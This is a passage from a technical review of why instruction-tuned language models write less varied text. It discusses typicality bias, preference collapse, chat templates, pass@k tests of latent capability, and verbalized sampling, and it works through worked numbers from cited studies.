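For longer responses, the average similarity of two responses replaces exact matching. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied. Suppose 90% of human stories open with dialogue and 10% with weather, while a model's split is 60% to 40%. Two human stories open the same way 82% of the time and two model stories 52% of the time, so R is 0.63.

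The team tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's programs were more varied than the human solutions, with about 35% more effective choices at the ratio of 0.74.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the human responses. As the number of examples grew, the ratios moved towards 1 from both sides. In theory, too, SFT can either raise or lower diversity. Random error in a small dataset tends to lower it. If people open half their stories with dialogue, one training run might learn 70% and another 30%. The average across the two runs is still 50%, but two stories from either model open the same way 58% of the time instead of 50%. A model that starts out more evenly spread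 than people can also err towards too much diversity, and this error can be larger.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the mismatch:

| C(model) − C(human) | ≤ √KL(human ‖ model)

C is the chance of a match or the average similarity. SFT minimises the divergence on the right, so a model that learns the human distribution almost perfectly must also be almost as varied as human writing. This guarantee is useful for short survey answers but not for stories. A story has hundreds of tokens, and an error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. The limit is then above 2, which is no constraint because C can't exceed 1.

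These results concern surveys and programs, so they don't show that models write more varied stories than people. They also compare models with people, whereas the Olmo 3 experiment measures how much variety is lost relative to a base model. A tuned model can lose much of its base model's variety and still be more varied than people if the base model was more erratic than they are. For example, the base model in Li and colleagues' study of flat fiction varied far more in style than the human authors did.

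### Which stage accounts for the loss

The case that SFT reduces diversity is strongest when the training examples come from a few tuned models, as in the Think line. SFT doesn't always have this effect. Training on a wider range of examples made Olmo 3's output more varied again, and training on human responses can make a model's output more or less varied.

DPO further reduced the variety in Olmo 3's stories. How much variety DPO removes depends on the task and on how much SFT has left. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had little effect on stories, which its rewards did not cover.

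Kirk and colleagues provide direct evidence that reinforcement learning from a learned reward reduces the diversity of summaries. The evidence from fiction also supports a loss, but it mostly compares models that went through several stages of training and doesn't give a reliable estimate of the loss's size. To measure the loss in fiction, researchers could take one SFT model that writes a wide range of stories, train copies of it against a reward model for fiction at several KL weights, and compare the variety of equally good stories before and after this training.

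## Why diversity falls

When β is small, the optimum of penalised training turns small differences in score into large differences in probability, so a slight but consistent bias in the scores can remove most of the variety in a model's output. Some researchers have proposed several sources for such a bias. Others argue that variety would fall even without one, because of how the training algorithm works or what the model learned before reinforcement learning.

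### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss of diversity to the people who label preference pairs. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar things and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The team therefore proposes that labellers favour predictable text even when it is no better than the alternative, a tendency they call typicality bias.

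To express the idea mathematically, the team measures how typical a text is by the probability that a base model gives it. The reward is then

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π_ref(y) + ε

where r_true is the real quality of response y and α is the strength of the bias. The noise term ε is the same for every response to a prompt, so it has no effect on which response wins. As with the endogenous reward, the logarithm becomes a power in the formula for the optimum, because exp(α · ln π_ref(y) / β) equals π_ref(y)^(α/β). The result is

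π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp( r_true(y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

This example uses the same four story openings, with β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, so γ = 6. The last two columns use the rewards from the earlier example, where the inventory is the best opening and the weather is the worst.

| Opening | Prior | Equal quality, γ = 6 | Unequal quality, no bias | Unequal quality, γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 60% | 98.5% | 0.3% | 89.5% |
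| Dialogue | 30% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 10.3% |
| A letter | 9% | 0.001% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| An inventory | 1% | under 0.001% | 93% | under 0.001% |

When all four openings are equally good, the bias has the same effect as sampling from the reference model at a temperature of 1/6. When they differ in quality, the bias can change which opening is more likely. The inventory opening would have to be 2.5 points better than the weather opening to become as likely, compared with 0.4 points without the bias.

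#### Testing for the bias

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset that rates replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether a base model's probabilities predicted which reply was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. By the Llama estimate, a reply one standard deviation more predictable than the other had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. Across all 28,283 pairs, after adjusting for differences in correctness, α was 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM.

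The team also drew 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. Five base models gave the preferred response the higher likelihood in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 labeled one of these datasets, so the result doesn't reflect only human taste. The rate was generally higher for larger models. That fits the hypothesis, but it would also happen if larger models are better at giving good text a high probability.

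Two equally correct replies can still differ in quality. One may be clearer, better organised or more complete, and it may also be easier for a base model to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so a test of whether a judge favours novelty has to hold quality fixed. The HelpSteer test holds only correctness fixed, so some of the measured α could be a reasonable preference for better replies.

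A second difficulty is that the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, but the team estimated α from the average per token. Suppose that two 500-token stories differ in predictability by 0.1 nats per token, or 50 nats in total. If α were 0.57 on the whole-response scale, the more predictable story would gain 28.5 points of reward, and labellers would choose it practically every time. In the HelpSteer pairs, labellers preferred the more predictable response only 59% of the time, even though the gap was about 0.6 nats per token, six times as large.

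For a 500-token story, a weight of 0.57 on the per-token average equals 0.57/500, or about 0.0011, on the total. With β at 0.1, γ is then 1.01, which barely changes the reference distribution. To reach a γ of 6, β would have to be about 0.0002. The measured bias could still favor some kinds of writing over others. If one kind of story is more predictable by 0.6 nats per token throughout, it gains 0.35 points of reward, which multiplies its odds by 33 at β = 0.1. The data therefore support a considerable advantage for predictable prose, but not the extreme sharpening that the formula gives when α is 0.57.

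The formula also uses the same model to measure typicality and as the starting point for reinforcement learning. The team measures typicality with a base model, but reinforcement learning usually starts from an SFT model. With separate models, the optimum is proportional to π_SFT · π_base^(α/β) · exp(r_true/β). The bias then favours text to which the base model assigns high probability. This may not be the text the SFT model writes most often, and in that case a mild bias could make the output more varied.

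Skobelev and colleagues note that a bias shared by most labellers persists as a preference dataset grows, and that even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it. Replacing people with models may not help either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research in which a model's apparent preference for its own writing turned out to be a preference for text it could easily predict, whoever wrote it. In the paper's own experiments, however, post-training made a model's writing more predictable but hardly changed how much it favoured predictable writing as a judge.

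### How a majority becomes unanimous

Variety can fall even when labellers share no bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a case in which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. Even if the reward model represents this split perfectly, a language model trained only to maximise the average score will give the first response every time.

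A KL penalty makes this result less extreme, but the final split then depends on β and the reference model as well as on readers' preferences. The table shows how often the optimal model would write spare prose in the earlier example, where 60% of readers prefer it to ornate prose.

| β | Reference model writes 20% spare | 50% spare | 80% spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 69% | 90% |
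| 0.1 | 94% | 98% | 99.6% |

The model's mix of styles matches its readers' preferences only when β is 1 and the reference model writes both styles equally often. At β = 1, the main distortion comes from the reference model, whose bias towards one style can outweigh those preferences. As β falls, the style most readers prefer increasingly dominates. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority preference practically disappears, preference collapse. They emphasise the distortion from the reference model, and show that replacing KL with another divergence of the same general family doesn't remove it.

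#### What matching the readers would require

Xiao and colleagues then ask which penalty would make the model reproduce the readers' split. They look for a function R of a response's probability such that maximising

Σ πᵢ · ( rᵢ + R(πᵢ) )

gives probabilities proportional to exp(rᵢ). At the maximum, rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢ · R′(πᵢ) must have the same value for every response. If the model matches the readers, rᵢ equals ln πᵢ plus a constant, so R + π · R′ must equal −ln π plus a constant. The left side is the derivative of π · R, and integrating both sides gives

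R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants don't affect which model is best, because they add the same amount to the total for any set of probabilities. That leaves −ln π, whose average is the entropy of the model's output. The objective now rewards the model for spreading its probability and no longer involves the pretrained model.

That creates a new problem, because nearly all possible texts are gibberish. For one good continuation of 24 tokens to be as likely as all the gibberish together, the reward model would have to score the gibberish about 258 points lower, and no reward model learns such a gap from ordinary preference pairs. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model OPT with this objective gave a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. A perplexity of 2,344 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 2,344 tokens at each step.

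The team's practical version rewards entropy only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and applies the usual KL penalty elsewhere. In the theory, this threshold applies to the probability of a whole response. But the team tested values from 0.1 to 0.5, and a 100-token response almost never has a probability that high. They presumably applied the threshold to each token instead, which the proof doesn't cover.

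To test this version, the researchers measured how far a model's relative probabilities for two responses diverged from the reward model's preferences. For Llama-2-7B, the divergence fell from 2.23 with standard training to 1.57 with the new objective, which means the model matched the reward model more closely. But the model's entropy, which the paper treats as a measure of diversity, also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, and the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254. Entropy was lower than under standard training at every setting in the published table for this model.

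A model whose probabilities match readers' preferences between individual texts can also fail to match their preferences between styles. Suppose there are ten times as many ornate stories as spare ones, and 60% of readers prefer the spare story in any pair with one of each. A model that matches this preference gives each spare story 1.5 times the probability of each ornate one, but it will still write ornate stories 87% of the time.

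Matching the mix of styles to readers' preferences doesn't always serve readers best. Suppose 60% of readers prefer spare prose and 40% prefer another style. A model that writes only spare prose gives 60% of readers the style they prefer. A model that mixes the two styles in the same 60/40 proportion, without information about the reader, does so for only 52% (0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4). Variety helps when each reader sees several responses. With two responses, the mixed model gives 76% of readers at least one story in their preferred style, while the other model still gives 60%. A reward that scores each response separately doesn't include this benefit, so it gives the model no incentive to preserve variety.

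### Reinforcing what is already common

Variety can also fall when the reward has no favourites. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, attributes this to how often the model samples each outcome. Its main theorem considers a model that chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes and follows the exact average gradient. For two outcomes i and j,

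rate of change of ln( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. The model samples a common outcome more often, so that outcome receives more updates. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one pulls ahead.

The earlier example of a model that had to answer either 1 or 2 shows how far this can go. Solving the equation gives the ratio between the two good answers as the badly formatted ones, which earn nothing, disappear:

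| Badly formatted answers | Ratio of 1 to 2 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2 to 1 |
| 10% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 1% | 8 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 23 to 1 |

Training has therefore reduced answer 2 from a third of the good answers to about 4%, though both answers earned the same reward throughout. The last step in the table takes roughly eight times as long as all the training before it, because the gradient shrinks as the average reward approaches the maximum. In the long run, the ratio grows only about as fast as the square root of training time. The paper describes the growth as exponential and collapse as inevitable, but its equation doesn't support claims that strong in this case.

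The paper's claims also go further than its proof. Its abstract describes a different rule, in which the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes in proportion to the difference between their rewards. Under that rule, outcomes with equal rewards would keep their original ratio. Natural policy gradient, an algorithm that adjusts each update for how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities, follows the rule in this simple setting. So the advantage of common outcomes depends partly on the training algorithm, not only on the goal of maximising average reward.

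The proof also leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls equally rewarded outcomes back towards their original ratio. For the simple model above, once only good answers remain, the strength of this pull is

2β · p₁ · p₂ · | ln(p₁/p₂) − ln(q₁/q₂) |

where q₁ and q₂ are the reference model's probabilities. The pull never disappears while both answers have some probability, but it weakens as one becomes rare. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the pull when one has fallen to 1% is about a quarter of its strength at 10%. With a small β and noisy updates, a model could easily stay near one answer for the rest of a training run.

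In one of the paper's experiments, a program moves through a grid to one of two end points with the same reward. There are 35 paths to the first and 7 to the second. If the program chose evenly among the paths, it would reach the first end point 83% of the time, but after GRPO training with a bonus for entropy, it did so almost every time. It had found both end points early in training, so a failure to discover the second does not explain the result. A language model may similarly come to favor a plot that can be told in many likely ways over one that depends on unusual wording.

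The paper also trained the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 on puzzles with several valid answers. In a task about cause and effect, repeated sampling found 16% of the valid answers after GRPO with a KL penalty, and 44% when the researchers scaled rewards to cancel the effect of sampling frequency. This is good evidence that sampling frequency affects variety. But the comparison doesn't include the model before GRPO, so it can't show how much variety ordinary GRPO removed, and none of the experiments involved prose.

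### Narrow examples and chat templates

A model can lose much of its variety during SFT, before it receives any reward, because a typical dataset leaves out many responses that would have been just as good. If this explanation is right, the loss of variety should depend on the examples in the dataset, and Olmo 3's second round of SFT suggests that it does.

The format of the SFT examples may also reduce diversity. Developers normally place these examples in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's response begins. Chatbot software adds the same markers to every prompt, though users never see them. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, suggest that a model learns to associate the markers with the narrow range of responses it saw during fine-tuning.

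To test this, they gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the template. The weights didn't change. For each of 512 story prompts from a dataset, a model wrote ten responses at a temperature of 1, and the team measured the average distance between their embeddings. These are the results for two of the three story datasets:

| Model | WritingPrompts, with template | Without | ROCStories, with template | Without |
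|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Removing the template increased variety in all 15 story comparisons, and in 41 of 45 comparisons across all nine tasks. The Tülu model had SFT but no preference training, so the effect doesn't require a reward model.

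Templates with meaningless markers, or with only the plain words "user" and "assistant", also gave less variety than the bare instruction. With the full template, the model's next-token probabilities were more concentrated over the first 50 tokens, and raising the temperature added less variety. Asking a small Llama model to be creative raised its score on WritingPrompts only from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 for the bare instruction.

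Part of the extra variety without the chat template may come from the model no longer treating the prompt as a request. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model in the usual chat format. It scored 0.31 on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, with the template and 0.16 without it, slightly below the base model's 0.18. When a reward model picked the best of several responses to general requests, responses written with the template also won more often, even when it chose from 32.

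To separate the effect of the markers from the effect of this mismatch between training and use, the team fine-tuned the same base model on the same data without chat markers and then used it without them. This model followed instructions as well as the one with the template, scoring 0.31 on IFEval.

| Embedding distance | WritingPrompts | ROCStories | Story Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and used with the template | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
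| Trained with the template, used without | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Trained and used without the template | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

If the markers alone caused the loss, the last two rows should be about equal. They are close only for WritingPrompts, where the model trained without markers kept about 80% of the gain, although Yun and colleagues describe the rows as on a par overall. On the other two datasets, it kept 31% and 18%. The markers may therefore have some effect of their own, but much of the diversity a bare prompt recovers on those two datasets seems to come from using the model outside the conditions in which it learned to behave as an assistant.

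### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in which of several equally good responses should survive and in what should bring the others back.

| Explanation | Which response should survive | What should restore variety |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias | The one the base model finds most predictable | Removing the reward for predictability |
| Majority amplification | The one most readers prefer, even slightly | A larger β, or separate rewards for groups of readers |
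| Frequency-weighted updates | One the model sampled often early in training, which may differ between runs | Giving rare outcomes more weight |
| Narrow SFT | The kind most common in the examples | More varied examples |
| Chat template | The kind the model learned to give inside the template | The same weights with a different format |

In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, the model usually settled on one number, even though there were no labellers or differences in taste. Variety can therefore collapse without typicality bias or a majority preference. The result fits a combination of frequency-weighted updates and chance, though choosing between two numbers is much simpler than writing a story.

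Measuring diversity after each training stage can rule out some causes for part of the loss. In the poem experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the diversity score of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after SFT, and to 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the fall came before any training on preferences, so typicality bias in the preference data can't explain that part. But Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. In that case, the preference data or DPO itself is a more plausible cause. Frequency-weighted sampling can't cause a loss during standard DPO, though, because the model doesn't generate responses while it trains.

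The names that models use most often in fiction, such as "Elias" and "Elara", are evidence against a simple version of typicality bias. These names are rare in the fiction used for pretraining, so a preference for familiar text should favour more common ones. This evidence isn't decisive, because a name's overall frequency differs from its probability after the request "Write a story". Researchers could estimate that probability by giving Olmo 3's base model the same request many times and counting the names in its stories.

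The most direct test of typicality bias would be to train two copies of a model, one on an ordinary reward and one on the same reward with the preference for predictable text removed. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting reward models to future work. A comparable test of majority amplification would be to train separate models on the choices of readers with different tastes and measure whether their combined output is more varied than that of one model trained on everyone's choices.

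Removing one cause might restore little diversity, because the causes can reinforce one another. Suppose a base model opens stories with weather twice as often as with dialogue, and SFT doubles this ratio to 4 to 1. A typicality bias then adds 0.1 points to the reward for opening with weather, and a slight majority preference adds another 0.1. At β = 0.1, each addition multiplies the odds by 2.7, so the final ratio is about 30 to 1, and weather opens 97% of the stories that begin in either way. Removing the effect of SFT would lower that share only to 94%, and removing either the typicality bias or the majority preference would lower it to 92%.

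## How latent capability is tested

Tests of latent capability check whether a base model could already produce a tuned model's good writing, and whether the tuned model can still produce what it now rarely writes. A few default samples can't show whether a tuned model has lost an ability or just seldom uses it. They also can't show whether training made the model able to write better stories, or whether the base model already wrote some equally good ones, too rarely for anyone to notice, and training only made them common.

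### Reach as a number of samples

Both questions need a definition of what a model can produce, and the most practical one is a number of samples. If a model writes some type of story with probability p, the chance that the type appears at least once in k independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Probability per story | 16 draws | 256 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |
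| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 63% |

If a type appears once in 100 stories, a researcher will usually miss it with 16 draws and find it with 256. Failing to find a type is therefore weak evidence that the model can't write it. If 256 stories include no inventory, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model's probability of writing one is below about 1.2%.

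*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems the model would solve at least once under unlimited resampling. Training expands capability if the tuned model can solve a problem that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts. It improves efficiency if both models can solve a problem but the tuned model does so more often.

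The distinction is useful, but researchers can't apply it literally. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model sampled without a cut-off would eventually write every possible text, including every correct solution, and nothing would lie outside its boundary. Nucleus sampling sets some probabilities to zero, but then the boundary depends on a sampling setting. In practice, researchers choose a number of draws, and their conclusions hold for that number.

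### Pass@k and the dispute over reasoning

For problems with checkable answers, the standard measure of reach is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Researchers usually draw a larger number of answers, n, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, for example, pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%.

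Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems in one attempt, and pass@k with a large k measures how many it can solve given many attempts. Training can move the two in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 51% because the tuned model rarely solves the harder problem even in 256 attempts.

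Testing a model with a single attempt per problem can understate what it is able to solve. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports results for the Olmo 3 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. On a single attempt, the base model was right 56% of the time and the final Think model 93%. With 16 attempts, every model in the study solved between 94% and 97% of the problems. Some of the base model's successes may be lucky, since a program that checks only the final number also accepts a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

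Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began a dispute over such results with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that base models overtake models trained with verifiable rewards when both get many attempts. In their view, the base model can already produce the correct lines of reasoning, and training makes it more likely to do so.

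The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an argument for this view. Reinforcement learning never introduces tokens from outside the base model's distribution, so it can only sharpen the choice among existing possibilities. But a solution can be practically unreachable even when every step in it is plausible. Suppose a proof requires ten choices, and the base model makes each one correctly 20% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10 million attempts. It would solve shorter problems that need only two of these choices 4% of the time, often enough to learn from them during training. If that training raised each rate to 80%, the tuned model would complete the long proof 11% of the time, using only tokens that the base model might also have chosen.

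*ProRL* (2025) defends reinforcement learning, objecting that earlier studies covered restricted domains and stopped training before real exploration could occur. The survey concludes that the outcome depends on how difficult the problems are. Training makes the model select correct answers more reliably on problems the base model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability.

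*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) addresses this more directly. It takes the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts and retests the model on them after each pass through the training data. Some became solvable, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the gain did not show in the overall pass@256.

Some of these changes would occur without any training. A base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. This affects the paper's other experiment less, because that experiment compares overall pass@256. It grouped the training updates by how many of eight attempts at a problem had succeeded. Using only the updates from the group with no successes raised pass@256 above the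 base model's on both benchmarks, while using groups with more successes could lower it. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model solves particular problems it previously failed, and whether gains outweigh losses may depend on which problems it trains on.

If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are equal and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by giving the model a teacher's guidance on a small number of problems near the limit of what it can solve. GRPO can then reinforce the attempts that succeed. This method raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training did. But the teacher supplies information that the model's own samples lacked, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone expands the range of problems a model can solve.

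### Why stories have no pass@k

These methods depend on a checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer. Stories need a judge instead, and even a very good judge makes too many mistakes for these methods. Suppose a base model writes an outstanding story once in 1,000 attempts, and a judge correctly classifies 95% of outstanding stories and 95% of the rest. From 1,000 stories, the judge would approve about 51, and probably only one of those would be outstanding.

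Pass@k would be meaningless with this judge. Even if a model never wrote an outstanding story, the judge would approve at least one of its stories in 56% of sets of 16, and in practically every set of 256. Taking the highest-scoring story doesn't solve the problem, because this tends to pick stories the judge has overrated. Human readers would make different mistakes, and few would read 256 stories for every prompt.

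The sample-based definition works better for features that a program or a reader can identify reliably, such as whether a story consists of repair invoices. Researchers can count how often a base model uses this form before and after training, but the count doesn't show whether the model uses it well.

### Giving a base model a better prompt

A base model may also look less capable than it is because it often continues a request instead of answering it. Developers can prevent this with in-context learning, in which they place a few example requests and answers before the real request so that an answer becomes the natural way to continue the document. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) proposed one such method, URIAL, as an alternative to tuning.

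The method leaves the weights unchanged, so anything the base model writes this way is something it could already write given that prompt. But the prompt also supplies information. If one of the examples is a good ghost story, the model can imitate it when asked for another, whereas examples that show only the format help it little. In the extreme case, almost any base model could copy the desired story from a prompt that contained it. A fair comparison would use the same examples for every request and give them to the tuned model as well.

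For fiction, prompts of this kind would allow a fairer comparison between Olmo 3's base model and its tuned versions. Any remaining gap in quality would better measure what training added to the writing.

West and Potts (2025) reach a conclusion more favourable to base models in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. Randomness is easier to test than creativity because results can be checked against a known distribution, such as that of a fair coin, while there is no equivalent standard for a good poem. Such comparisons measure how tuning changes a model's ordinary answers, but a different prompt might still restore what tuning took away. One method that could do this is to keep asking for another answer in the same conversation, which Zhang and colleagues take from West and Potts.

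### Choosing better stories than the model writes

A model may also show unused ability when it chooses among its own stories. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) define a generation–verification gap as the average quality of the story a model selects from N of its own, minus the average quality of a single story. To measure it, they had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters write N stories for each prompt, compare every pair and select the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared the selected story with five others for the same prompt.

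The selected stories won more than half of these comparisons even when the model chose between only two. The win rate rose with N, and the larger model gained more at every N. The paper calls these models base models, but they had already been through instruction tuning. The experiment therefore shows that a tuned model can write better stories than its average one, but it doesn't test what a purely pretrained model can write. The experiment uses GPT-5.2's judgments to measure story quality, so the gap may partly reflect preferences that GPT-5.2 shares with the Qwen models.

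For a choice between two stories, Motwani and colleagues show that

gap = μ · ν

where μ is the average difference in quality between two stories, and ν is how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%, counting pairs with a large difference more heavily. Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1, two stories differ by 0.2 on average, and the model picks the better one 60% of the time, whatever the difference. The gap is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A perfect judge would raise it to 0.1.

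The gap is zero if the stories are equally good or if the model can't tell which is better, and negative if the model tends to prefer the worse one. A small gap may mean that the two draws are too alike for the choice to matter, or that the model is a poor judge of them, so it doesn't prove that the model can't write better stories.

The same choices can also be used to train a model. In an idealised update that rewards stories for their win rate, average quality rises by about gap/(2β) when the KL weight β is large. Motwani and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model this way, using a frozen copy of it as the judge. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, whereas three independent votes with a 70.5% preference rate would agree on about 38%. In comparisons judged by GPT-5.2,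 training raised the model's win rate against the untrained 8-billion-parameter model from 12% to 40%.

The model improved with some help from the researchers, who gave the judge a list of criteria to apply. The judge also became less useful as training went on. When the team trained the model on a single criterion, its stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

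### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the loss of diversity to typicality bias. They also propose a prompting method, verbalized sampling, that recovers some of the lost diversity. The user asks the model to sample five responses at random and give each a numerical probability. The user can request samples from the full distribution or only from its tails, where every response has a probability below 0.10.

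The researchers argue that a tuned model gives the most typical answer to any request, so they suggest requests whose typical answer is varied. Asking for one joke about coffee produces the most typical joke, but asking for several jokes with their probabilities calls for a distribution. The researchers expect the most typical distribution to resemble what the model learned during pretraining.

In one example, the task was to write a short story beginning "Without a goodbye,". In all three stories from the ordinary prompt, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. The three stories from verbalized sampling are about an email from an old friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses while people are dancing.

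The team tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, using 100 prompts for each and 30 responses per prompt. Measured by embedding distance, it made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as the ordinary prompt did. People also rated the variety of pairs of responses, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

| Task | Ordinary prompt | Request for a list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
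| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list achieved 93% of the improvement, so the probabilities added little. For stories, the list alone achieved only about 6%. These ratings cover ten topics per task, a small sample for such a detailed comparison.

The standard version of the prompt increased diversity but somewhat lowered the quality of poems, though less for larger models. Versions that first asked for step-by-step thinking, or spread the request over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored quality. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

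For Tülu 3 70B after DPO, an ordinary prompt for poems kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity, and verbalized sampling kept 66.8%. These figures come from one model and one task. They compare only amounts of variety, so the recovered poems may not resemble the ones the base model would have written. With verbalized sampling, the model also writes five poems in one response, so it can avoid repeating itself, which it can't do when each poem is sampled separately.

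The evidence of a match with pretraining is better for closed lists than for stories, which have no comparable reference list. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, its average distribution differed from the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus by a KL divergence of only 0.12. Showing that the ability survives doesn't require a match, because the prompt changed none of the weights and the models still wrote kinds of text that the ordinary prompt seldom produced.

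*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* seems to contradict this result. It concludes that training determines the loss of diversity in Olmo 3 and that methods applied while the model generates text can't fix it alone. But the only such method the researchers tested was removing the written reasoning. They didn't ask the model for several answers or for probabilities, so their result doesn't show how much variety a better prompt would restore. Olmo 3 might recover less variety than Tülu 3 did, since the two models differ in size and training.

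### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Verbalized sampling assumes that a model can write out a distribution even if its separate answers don't follow it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested separately whether models can describe a distribution and whether they can sample from it. They measured error as total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the target is A 70% of the time and B 30%, a model that always gives A has an error of 0.3.

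GPT-4o, asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, answered 42 in 78% of cases. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases. Researchers also gave it five target distributions and had it produce one draw at a time, using eight prompts, some of which named the bias or described the steps of a sampling procedure. The average error was between 0.43 and 0.52. With two other prompts, the model had to give the whole distribution in one response, as a list of examples or a set of probabilities, and the average error was 0.03.

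The instructions in the first experiment stated the target, so the model could have reached 0.03 by repeating it. A second experiment, on 100 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, is a stronger test because the prompt didn't contain the answer. GPT-4o's error against the real survey was 0.46 when it answered each question in the role of 100 different people, and 0.22 when it described the public's answers directly. Even on the 25 questions it described worst, the description was more accurate than the role-play, with an error of 0.34 compared with 0.49.

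Raising the temperature couldn't have corrected errors this large. On some targets, the logit of the favoured answer was 14 higher than that of the next one. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split requires a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, but the service allowed at most 2. At a temperature of 2, the less likely answer would still appear less than once in 1,000 draws. Prompting the model for the whole distribution avoids this problem because it doesn't require separate draws.

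Jang and colleagues also compared base models with their tuned versions on five targets:

| Model | Error before tuning | Error after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

This supports the claim about randomness in West and Potts' title, with two reservations. All three base models failed on both targets with five unequal options, so they were not reliable samplers either. On one target, a 70/30 split, the tuned Llama model was more accurate than its base model.

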